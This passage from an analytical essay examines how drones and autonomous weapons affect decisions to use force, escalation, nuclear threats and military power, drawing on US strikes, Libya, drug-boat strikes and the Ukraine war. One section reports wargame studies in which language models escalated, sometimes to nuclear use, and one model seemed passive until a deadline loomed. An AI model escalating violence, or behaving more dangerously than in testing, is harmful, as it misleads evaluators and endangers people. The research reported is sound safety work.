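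This comparison involves only two presidents, and Macdonald and Schneider acknowledge that part of the increase came from having more and better drones. Still, it suggests that drones appeal most to leaders who would otherwise hold back because of the danger to soldiers, since a leader who doesn't mind risk has less use for a weapon that removes it. If so, machines would make cautious leaders behave more like bold ones.

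*Strategic Drones* (Alfano, Clarr and colleagues, 2025) examines whether presidents use drones for political gain, using data on American strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. Under Obama, the weekly incidence of drone strikes rose by 35 percentage points in the five weeks before presidential and midterm elections, while strikes from crewed aircraft did not increase. After the elections, drone strikes returned to their usual level. We would expect them to fall below that level if the White House had only brought forward strikes it had already planned, so at least some of the strikes were probably additional.

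Alfano and colleagues used the weather to check that this was not a coincidence. Thick cloud makes drone strikes harder, and presidents cannot control it. When the sky over one country was unusually cloudy before an election, strikes increased in the other three. Clouds had no such effect during most of the year. When the weather prevented strikes, they also tended to happen later, near the end of the 60 days that a presidential approval lasted. Both results suggest that somebody particularly wanted strikes before the vote.

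Drone strikes were also more common in weeks when cable news was more negative about the president, except when a major disaster dominated the news. This is some of the best evidence that leaders use force more freely when none of their own people are in danger. But the period included only four national elections, and Alfano and colleagues found no similar increase before elections under Donald Trump, who delegated much of his authority over drones to the military. They think lower public support explains why crewed strikes did not increase, but Walsh and Schulzke found drones and crewed aircraft equally popular. Obama's closer control over drones might instead explain why drone strikes increased and crewed strikes did not. The study also covers only the timing and number of strikes in existing campaigns, so it provides little evidence about whether a president would start a new war.

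### When an operation counts as "hostilities"

The law can make danger to soldiers matter even if voters are indifferent to it. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often fought without a declaration. In 1973, after the Vietnam War, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. It requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending armed forces into "hostilities", according to *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The president must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress approves it, with up to 30 more days if the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

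The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". If bombing a country from a safe distance does not count as hostilities, the resolution's 60-day limit never applies, and a president can continue the bombing without asking Congress to authorize it.

In March 2011, the United States and its allies began bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional approval ran out in May. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. There were no American ground troops, and no Americans had died in the fighting. Walsh and Schulzke report that the Pentagon acknowledged 145 drone strikes in Libya between 23 April and 20 October.

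Koh's argument depended on how little harm Gaddafi's forces could do to Americans, so it covered piloted missions over Libya as well as drones. In June, the House of Representatives refused to authorise the operation but also voted down a bill to restrict its funding, so the bombing continued.

There is a case for reading the War Powers Resolution as not covering attacks that put no American troops at risk. The resolution concerns the introduction of American armed forces into hostilities, and Congress wrote it after more than 50,000 Americans had died in Vietnam. Launching a missile from hundreds of miles away may not seem to introduce forces into hostilities. But Congress has other reasons to control wars, and they apply even when the people firing the missiles are safe. Wars cost money, kill foreigners and can provoke retaliation years later.

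The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president and federal agencies, has applied a similar idea to the Constitution. It considers an operation's nature, scope and duration to decide whether the operation is a war that needs Congress's approval. In its 2011 opinion on Libya, the office said a war usually requires a prolonged operation in which American personnel face significant risk for a substantial period. Under both tests, better machines let a president use more force without Congress's approval.

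### Strikes on alleged drug boats

In early September 2025, the United States attacked a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people whom President Trump's administration accused of smuggling drugs from Venezuela. More strikes followed in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Shortly before the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that the strikes could continue without their approval because they were not hostilities. Lyngaas reported the briefing for CNN in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn’t need its approval for military strikes*. Officials said that most of the strikes were carried out by drones launched from ships too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger Americans.

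This goes further than the argument about Libya because it relied mainly on the safety of American forces, which Koh had combined with three other conditions, including a limited mission. It is also hard to reconcile with the administration's reason for killing the people on the boats. According to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, the Office of Legal Counsel reportedly considers the strikes lawful because the United States is in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels. The administration was therefore claiming wartime powers while denying that the operation was the kind of fighting Congress has a right to end.

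Many legal experts rejected this position. The *Boat Strikes Syllabus Supplement* from Just Security, a legal journal, includes an article that calls it an effort to circumvent the War Powers Resolution. The journal had judged that the first strike alone was probably too small to count as a war in the constitutional sense. A long series of small strikes is harder to classify, because no single one seems large enough to require a vote.

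The Intercept (2025) reports that senior military and civilian lawyers had questioned whether the plans were legal, and that the Office of Legal Counsel wrote a classified opinion that summer promising legal immunity to people who took part. This shows that the administration still depended on officers and drone crews, who might have refused if they expected prosecution. With fully autonomous weapons, it would need to reassure far fewer people.

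### Congress in 2026

The administration soon used force in ways that did endanger Americans. In January 2026, US troops captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and later that year the United States went to war with Iran. When the war began, Just Security wrote that the administration had given no legal justification for it and had released only one legal memorandum on the use of force, which concerned Venezuela.

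Iran can fire missiles at American ships and bases, so the administration could hardly argue that its forces were out of Iran's reach. Congress still did not stop the war. In July, four Republicans joined the Democrats in the House to pass a measure rebuking the president, but the Senate rejected a separate attempt to limit his war powers, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). The Senate rejected another resolution in September, although one more Republican supported it, CBS News reported in *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026).

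These votes suggest that party loyalty can matter more than danger to soldiers. If Congress will not restrain a president even when American lives are at risk, replacing soldiers with machines would remove less restraint. The House did act while the conflict was escalating, which fits the idea that legislators become more assertive as a war grows more dangerous, but a single vote is weak evidence.

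The legal argument may still matter for smaller operations. Members of Congress find it easier to ignore a dispute over the meaning of "hostilities" than to vote openly for a war. Congress could make the dispute harder to ignore by defining the word to include any repeated use of lethal force abroad, whether or not American personnel are in danger. A president could veto such a law, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to override the veto.

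### Wars that leaders already wanted

The cases of Libya and the drug boats show that leaders use their soldiers' safety to justify avoiding the legislature, but not that drones caused either operation. A leader may decide to attack for other reasons and then choose the safest weapon available. In Libya, the United States and its allies bombed from crewed aircraft for weeks before the first American drone strike, so the intervention would probably have happened without drones. Crewed aircraft could also have destroyed the small boats with little danger to their pilots.

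Leaders choose weapons to suit a conflict, so comparing wars fought with drones to wars fought with soldiers can overstate or understate how much drones weaken voters' restraint on leaders. If leaders save drones for minor operations that voters hardly notice, drones will seem to weaken that restraint even if they have no effect on it. The comparison may instead understate how much easier drones make it to fight if leaders use them mostly against enemies who would kill many ground troops.

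Whether drones increase the use of force depends on what a leader would have done without them. In an account published by CNAS (2018), a Washington research organisation, someone who had attended government meetings on drones recalled that they appealed partly because they gave policymakers options where there had been none. In such cases drones add to the use of force, but in others they replace more destructive military action. Walsh and Schulzke cite estimates of as many as 800 civilian casualties from drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, though some estimates are much higher. By comparison, the US military counted about 66,000 civilian deaths in Iraq between 2004 and 2009.

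A president who uses drones in five countries instead of occupying one may start more conflicts while killing far fewer people. Each decision does less harm, though voters have less influence over it. This trade-off would be bad if the small operations grew into large wars, or if machines became good enough to fight the large wars too.

### Wars fought despite heavy casualties

Recent wars show that many leaders will accept heavy casualties, so they do not need machines to replace soldiers before they go to war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and kept fighting after hundreds of thousands of its soldiers had been killed or wounded. Ethiopia's government fought a very bloody war in the Tigray region from 2020 to 2022, and Sudan's army and a rival paramilitary force began another in 2023. Some of these armies used drones, but all of them suffered heavy losses.

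If autocrats will start and continue wars that kill so many of their soldiers, those deaths are not restraining them very much. Replacing soldiers with machines would then affect their decisions less than critics of autonomous weapons suggest. But the prospect of casualties may have deterred autocrats from starting other wars, which a list of actual wars would not include.

Even the Russian government seems to care about whose deaths the public notices. When it called up about 300,000 reservists in September 2022, many men fled the country. It then relied heavily on prisoners, who could earn a pardon by fighting, and on volunteers, who received large bonuses and came disproportionately from poorer regions. The government would have had little reason to spend so much on recruiting them if casualties carried no political risk. Machines would give autocrats another way to reduce that risk, and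 would help them continue a war after they had run out of willing recruits.

Military casualties restrain democratic leaders more than autocrats, so replacing soldiers with machines would remove more restraint in democracies. Osama bin Laden, among others, claimed that the US withdrawal from Somalia proved Americans were unwilling to bear the losses of war. Machines could make it harder to defeat a democracy by inflicting casualties, which would reduce the advantage of autocrats who can tolerate losing more soldiers. But the democracy's voters would have less say in when it fights.

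## Whether more frequent use of force leads to larger wars

A government that uses force in more disputes does not necessarily fight more large wars, because most clashes stay small. The number of large wars also depends on how often clashes escalate, meaning that they intensify or spread to new areas. In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) accepts that drones make it easier to start using force, but argues that they also make each clash less likely to escalate. He calls this "remote-controlled restraint".

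He gives two reasons why a government would hold back after losing a drone. First, governments retaliate partly to prevent further attacks, and there is less need to do so when the loss is only a cheap machine. Second, the government is less angry because nobody has died, and anger makes people want to punish an enemy and take more risks to do so. The government may even be able to deny the loss, since the enemy has no captured pilot to display.

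### Wargames about a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg tested this theory by randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played the planning staff at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

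All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven games is a very small sample, but this result is unlikely to be luck. If three teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35.

The drone teams proposed milder measures, such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, moving flights away from the border or putting US forces on higher alert. Some participants joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator". In the crewed games, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off", and two teams decided to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even so, the teams talked more about preventing future attacks than about punishing Katunia, so the evidence that anger played a role is weaker.

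The drone teams might not have stayed restrained after losing a second drone. One team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again, and wanted fighter jets to escort later drone flights, which would put pilots in range of the same missiles. According to *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), the dissertation that first described the games, another team agreed to destroy the missile site but then settled for a show of force. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from countries with few drones. This gives countries with large fleets an advantage, because they can keep sending drones into a dispute and accept the losses.

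Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar shootdown. They preferred milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even compared with cases in which a pilot survived. His dissertation gives exact figures for a survey of 78 officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site:

| What the US lost | Chose a show of force or an airstrike | Chose an airstrike |
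|---|---|---|
| Drone | 37% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 26% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81% | 57% |

Each row represents only about 20 officers, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But a survey of 1,609 members of the American public found a similar pattern. About 20% chose one of the two military responses when a drone was lost, compared with 36% when the pilot was rescued and 47% when the pilot died.

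Neither the games nor the surveys show whether a war would have followed. No one played Katunia, so it never responded to the strikes. The participants were also mostly soldiers and officers, but in a real crisis elected leaders would usually make the final decision, and they might worry more about public opinion.

### Shootdowns in 2015 and 2019

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and the pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent a warship with air-defence missiles to the Mediterranean, and imposed sanctions on Turkey.

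Factors other than the pilot's death could also explain the difference. The jet was the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months, so Russian leaders may have wanted to prevent a third loss. They could deny owning the drone but not the jet. Russia was already bombing rebels in Syria, so it might have carried out some of the later strikes anyway.

In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone that had cost about $130 million, more than seven times the price of a crewed MC-12 surveillance plane. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack. Trump later said he had called off airstrikes ten minutes before they were due because they might have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate.

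This case fits the theory better, since President Trump gave the lack of a crew as a reason for restraint, though he had other reasons, including his promises to avoid new wars in the Middle East. The case also shows how close a government can come to bombing another country over the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The death of a crew does not always lead to strikes. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

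### More intrusions and more shootdowns

Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book *The Remote Revolution* extends the argument from single shootdowns to relations between rival countries. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning ways for governments to use force that others treat as less serious than sending pilots. In 2025, for example, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory. But when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

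This example also shows a drawback of restraint. If governments expect little retaliation for destroying a drone, they will be quicker to fire at one. Lin-Greenberg asked the 78 officers how far the United States should go against an armed aircraft approaching one of its bases. About 51% were willing to shoot down a drone, compared with 10% for an equally threatening crewed jet. In the wargames, teams facing a jet wondered whether its pilot was lost, defecting or having radio trouble, while those facing a drone were quicker to assume it was hostile.

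If the country defending its airspace and the country sending aircraft both behaved like these officers, a drone flight would have roughly an 11% chance of leading to a retaliatory airstrike (0.51 × 0.21). A crewed flight would have roughly a 6% chance, even if every shootdown killed the pilot (0.10 × 0.57). The two questions described different situations and few officers answered them, so these figures are not estimates of real risks. But they show that drones could lead to more airstrikes even though governments are less likely to retaliate for each loss.

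A drone can also start a chain of events that puts pilots in danger. In February 2018, an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel shot it down and sent jets to attack its control site, and Syrian forces shot down one of the jets. The pilot survived, but Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences. As Lin-Greenberg would expect, the strongest retaliation followed the loss of the crewed jet, even though a drone had started the exchange.

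### Adding up frequency and severity

In a book note for the *Journal of Peace Research*, Alnajar praises the experiments but objects that Lin-Greenberg uses evidence about individual incidents to give policy advice about whole conflicts. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but milder, but he doesn't work out whether they increase or reduce violence overall. He concedes that drones narrow the bargaining range between rivals, yet three pages later he suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports without listing this among his caveats.

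Drones could lead to more large wars even if they make each operation less likely to escalate, because leaders may use force more often. In an example with invented numbers, leaders without drones use force in 4 of 20 crises, and 25% of these operations escalate, which produces one larger war on average. With drones, leaders use force in 12 of the 20 crises, and only 10% of the operations escalate, but the average rises to 1.2 larger wars. To keep the average at one, the risk per operation would have to fall to about 8%.

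The increase comes entirely from the extra operations. In the 4 crises where leaders would have used force anyway, drones reduce the expected number of larger wars from 1 to 0.4. In the 8 crises where they would otherwise have held back, drones add 0.8. Ideally, leaders would use drones only to replace crewed aircraft, but a rule requiring this would be very hard to enforce because outsiders cannot tell what a leader would have done without drones.

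So far the example assumes that a crisis becomes a larger war only if someone uses force early on. Suppose instead that 5% of the crises without early force also escalate. Then there are 1.8 larger wars without drones (1 + 16 × 0.05) and 1.6 with them (1.2 + 8 × 0.05), so drones slightly reduce the number of larger wars. The totals are equal when this background risk is 2.5%. Experiments about lost aircraft cannot measure the background risk, so even very good evidence of restraint would not settle whether drones lead to more large wars.

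Counting larger wars also leaves out deaths in operations that never escalate. If each small operation kills 50 people, the 3 that stay small without drones kill 150, while the 10.8 that stay small with drones kill 540. Lin-Greenberg mostly studies how a country reacts when it loses a drone, rather than how much its drones hurt other people. Alnajar notes that the book's systematic case studies end in May 2022, before Russia began bombarding Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones. Those attacks have done great damage without spreading the war to other countries.

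### When machines respond to machines

Lin-Greenberg studied drones that people fly, and he leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous. Part of his theory should still apply, since an autonomous aircraft also has no crew, so its loss should cause little anger. But in the wargames, people had half an hour to discuss whether a Predator was worth a war, and the team that wanted to destroy the missile site had time to change its mind. If a commander has set autonomous weapons to return fire, they may destroy the site before anyone can discuss it.

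The greatest worry is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes the concern that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Prices soon recovered, and exchanges can now pause trading when prices fall too fast, but two countries at war have no equivalent body that can pause the fighting for both of them.

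Whether fast autonomous weapons escalate a clash depends on how they are set to respond. Suppose each side's weapons answer an attack with 10% more force than they received, and each response takes two seconds. After a minute, the attacks are about 17 times as strong as the first one (1.1³⁰). If the weapons instead answer with 10% less force, the attacks shrink to about 4% of their original strength (0.9³⁰). In that case, fast machines could end a clash before angry people had time to make it worse. Real fighting would be slower, because missiles take time to arrive and stocks run out. The danger is that neither side knows the other's rules, and that a mistake in those rules can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

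In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, which gave them a reason to reduce human control just as the crisis became more dangerous. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. This was one exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

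*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played military or foreign-policy decision-makers. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but all five showed some escalation, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear attack. A model that is peaceful in 99 crises may still start a nuclear war in the hundredth, so its average behaviour can be a poor measure of the danger.

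Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none withdrew or gave the opponent what it wanted. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply. One model seemed passive in open-ended games, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. A government that tested this model only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

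In Payne's game, accidents also occasionally made a model's choice more aggressive, and only that model was told the change was unintentional. Autonomous weapons could create the same problem, because a government whose drone malfunctions may struggle to convince its opponent that it did not order the attack.

These experiments are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than about AI advisers, because a drone's targeting software does not decide whether to start a nuclear war. A language model playing a president also does not risk losing a real country, and AI companies have since released newer models that may behave differently. Still, Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. There is little reason to assume that machines will be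 as restrained as Lin-Greenberg's drone teams unless someone designs and tests them for restraint.

### Automated nuclear threats

A government may not want to program restraint into its machines. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate in kind is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Letting a computer launch nuclear weapons could have a similar effect, since the computer would not take the consequences into account unless someone had programmed it to.

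Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and would launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Europe, including the UK, if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Half read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and half that an AI system would launch automatically. Those who read about the AI system thought a nuclear attack was 12 percentage points more likely, if NATO intervened, than those who read about Putin did. About 20% of the AI group strongly opposed intervening, compared with 11% of the Putin group.

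The effect was less consistent in later tests. A second survey of about 1,060 people left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would have the final say. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on support for intervening was no longer statistically significant. The third test, described in an earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), involved 117 members of the UK Parliament. They put the chance of a nuclear attack at just under 40% with or without automation, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support intervening when the threat was automated. Automation may have made them less sure of their estimates, or they may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for giving in to a machine.

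If automated threats work, a nuclear power could take territory from a weaker neighbour without a larger war, because the neighbour's allies would be too frightened to help. In a count of wars, this would look like restraint. The country making the threat would also be more likely to launch by mistake. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An automated launch system connected to those sensors might have fired. Even Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were killed, left the final decision to an officer in a bunker.

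How tempting a country finds automation may depend on how well its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is confident it can retaliate later has less reason to let a computer retaliate immediately. But this confidence removes only the defensive motive for automation. A government that wants to frighten others into concessions would still gain from appearing unable to stop its own weapons.

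The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, while Russia has not. Other countries would find it hard to check these commitments, because a software update could remove the human decision without visibly changing the missiles.

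## Which states gain military power from autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons both narrow and widen the military gap between strong and weak states. Many are cheap, so a poor country or an armed group can use them to wreck ships, aircraft and power stations that cost thousands of times as much. But building them in large numbers and guiding them well takes factories, chips, data and satellites, and rich states have more of all of these. Machines can also do some of the work of soldiers, so military strength depends less on how many young people a country has and more on what it can make or buy.

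In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at bombers on airfields, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around half of those destroyed. Even on the lower estimate, drones that each cost about as much as a used car destroyed bombers that Russia can no longer build.

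Armed groups can benefit too. From late 2023, the Houthis, who control much of Yemen but have hardly any navy or air force, used drones and missiles to drive a large share of the world's container ships away from the Red Sea. However, they relied on Iran for designs and parts, so a weak group may still need a stronger sponsor even if its weapons are cheap.

### What it costs to stop a cheap drone

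Military analysts often compare what a defender spends to stop an attack with what the attacker spent on it. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities are a good example. They mostly use the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia now builds itself. The basic version flies to coordinates that a person enters before launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but the same comparison applies to drones that pick their own targets.

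Analysts at CSIS estimated in 2025 that a Shahed drone costs about $35,000. US Army budget documents put the newest missile for the Patriot air defence system at about $4 million. If every missile hits, the defender spends about $114 for each dollar the attacker spends (4,000,000 ÷ 35,000).

If Russia launched 500 Shahed drones in one night, the attack would cost it $17.5 million, while stopping them all with Patriot missiles would cost $2 billion. The defender would run out of missiles long before Russia ran out of money, because the manufacturer delivered only about 620 of them in 2025, and stopping this one attack would use up nearly ten months of production.

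Ukraine has therefore never relied on Patriots to stop Shaheds. It saves Patriots mainly for ballistic missiles, and stops drones with machine guns, jamming, helicopters and, increasingly, small interceptor drones that ram the target or explode beside it. Ukrainian manufacturers sell these interceptors for roughly $2,500 each. If half of them hit, the defender needs two on average for each Shahed, which costs $5,000, so the attacker spends $7 for each dollar the defender spends.

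| Defender's weapon | Price | Share that hit (assumed) | Average cost of stopping one Shahed | Defender's cost per dollar of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 100% | $4 million | $114 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,500 | 50% | $5,000 | $0.14 |

The result does not depend much on the assumed hit rate. Even if only one interceptor in 14 hit, the two sides would spend the same amount. The table leaves out the radars that find the Shaheds and the crews that fly the interceptors. Trained crews are scarce, which is one reason to automate the final approach.

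A defender also has to consider the value of what the drone would hit, not just the price of the interceptor. It makes sense to fire a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone that is about to hit a hospital or a $100 million power station, but not to save a $1 million warehouse. If the defender has only expensive missiles, an attacker can therefore destroy many warehouses. With cheap interceptors, the defender can afford to protect the warehouses too.

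Russia has adapted in turn by adding cheap decoys, which waste interceptors, and jet-powered Shaheds, which are harder to catch but cost more. It also fires ballistic missiles, which small interceptor drones cannot stop. A state that can afford several kinds of weapon can thus keep forcing its opponent to buy expensive defences.

Cheap interceptors change who gains from cheap drones. A poor attacker can exhaust a rich defender when stopping a drone costs 114 times as much as building one, but not when stopping it costs a seventh as much, because the attacker would then have to outspend the defender. The same change helps a poor defender, such as Ukraine, survive attacks by a richer country. It has also given Ukraine some influence abroad, and during the 2026 war with Iran, Ukraine sent specialists in shooting down drones to several Gulf states.

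### Factories, data and fewer soldiers

If both sides can buy cheap drones, the richer side can buy more of them and improve them faster. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed, because the drone no longer depends on constant manual control. A million drones with this software could therefore hit as many targets as three or four million without it. Target-recognition software has extended the range at which a drone can lock on from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat.

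Target-recognition software needs continuous updates with real battlefield images because enemies change their camouflage and decoys. A country at war collects these images every day, while a country at peace may have to buy them or rely on an ally. Ukraine therefore has data that much richer states lack, which makes data an exception to the rule that expensive inputs favour rich states. Satellites and chip factories still follow that rule, because hardly any country can build its own.

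Replacing soldiers with machines affects the balance differently, because a country can then defend itself with fewer people but more money. In an example with invented numbers, a country needs 200 soldiers at the front for each kilometre of a 500-kilometre border. If each soldier spends a third of the time there, the country needs 300,000 soldiers. If drones and robots reduce the number at the front to 50 per kilometre, it needs only 75,000 soldiers, but using up 1,000 drones per kilometre each year at $1,000 apiece adds $500 million to its annual costs.

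A rich country of 5 million people would gain a lot by spending $500 million on autonomous weapons instead of raising 300,000 soldiers, because it has the money but could hardly find that many soldiers. A poor country of 100 million would gain much less, because it already has enough soldiers and $500 million may be a large part of its military budget. Rich countries with few young people would benefit most. Examples are the United Arab Emirates, which has only about a million citizens, and South Korea, whose armed forces shrank by about 20% in six years, largely because of low birth rates. Populous poor countries would lose one of their few military advantages, a large supply of soldiers.

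### Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether cheap weapons help weaker states, richer states or both. Russia has more than four times as many people as the part of Ukraine that the Ukrainian government controls, and an economy about ten times as large. As drones have become more important, Ukraine has not gained steadily and Russia has not won, which suggests that cheap weapons help both.

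Ukraine has kept up with Russia in drone numbers. Its government said the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. A pilot steers these small drones into a target using video from an onboard camera. President Vladimir Putin said Russian forces received about 1.5 million drones in 2024. Neither government's figures are easy to check, and foreign donors paid for part of Ukraine's production. Russia has a clear lead in long-range attack drones and launched more than 50,000 at Ukraine in 2025.

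In the war in Ukraine, drones have made it very hard for either army to advance, since pilots can see and attack almost anything that moves within many kilometres of the front. Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, despite its larger army. This suggests cheap drones have helped the weaker country avoid defeat, though minefields, artillery and foreign aid also slowed Russia.

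But Russia has gained from cheap drones as well. For three years, dense air defences and jamming prevented both sides from using aircraft to cut the supply routes behind the front. Russia then adapted its small drones to reach these routes and disrupt supplies, which its larger air force had failed to do with crewed jets. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* links this to Russian advances in several areas in 2025.

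Russia is also good at copying what works. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how civilian engineers experiment quickly outside the official arms industry, and the state scales up only the designs that have succeeded in battle. One result is the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian analysts say has no equipment for operator control. It finds its own targets and seems to coordinate with other drones by recognising markings painted on them. A small country's inventions give it only a brief advantage if a large country can adopt them within months.

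#### Robots and infantry

Machines have replaced some soldiers on the ground. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots. In July 2025, another brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months.

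Most of these missions carry supplies or evacuate the wounded. This spares soldiers who would otherwise drive or walk through an area full of drones, but people still have to hold most of the trenches. Ukraine has struggled to find enough men to conscript, and it would not need to keep conscripting them if robots were a good substitute for infantry.

When both sides have drones, as in Ukraine, drones mainly make fighting more dangerous for soldiers. CSIS analysts estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties, including up to 325,000 deaths, and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000, including up to 140,000 deaths. Ukrainian officials attribute most of the recent casualties to drones.

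These estimates imply that Russia has suffered at least twice as many casualties as Ukraine, but Ukraine's are a larger share of its population. Russia's casualties equal about 0.8% of its people, and Ukraine's equal between 1.4% and 2% of the 30 to 35 million who live under its government's control. Drones have weakened the link between population and military strength, but a smaller country still runs short of soldiers first.

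#### Dependence on foreign parts

Russia's most advanced drones contain American computers. *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* (United24 Media) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson module in an upgraded Shahed and believes it helps the drone recognise targets and steer without satellite navigation. Nvidia does not sell these modules in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that resellers do. The modules cost only a few hundred dollars, and hobbyists and factories use them worldwide.

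Export controls are therefore a weak way to keep autonomous weapons from a determined state. They work better for large data centres, which are hard to smuggle, than for pocket-sized computers. Dependence on China is harder to escape than export controls, because both armies use huge numbers of Chinese motors, batteries and cameras. If China stopped selling these parts to only one side, it could do that side more damage than most weapons.

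Satellites give their owners even more direct power. In February 2026, SpaceX blocked all Starlink terminals in Ukraine that the Ukrainian government had not approved, which cut off Russian units that relied on smuggled ones. Ukraine is just as exposed, since its own forces use Starlink everywhere. In March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to pressure it to negotiate. Drones have made Ukraine stronger against Russia but more dependent on foreign companies and governments.

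### Azerbaijan's drones against Armenia

Ukraine and Russia can answer each other's drones with similar ones, but Armenia could not do this in autumn 2020, when Azerbaijan attacked to regain Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that ethnic Armenians had controlled since the 1990s. Azerbaijan had about three times as many people as Armenia and, thanks to its oil, spent over three times as much on its armed forces. It had bought remotely piloted TB2 drones from Turkey and, from Israel, several kinds of loitering munition, which circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it. One of these, the Harop, can home in on enemy radar without an operator.

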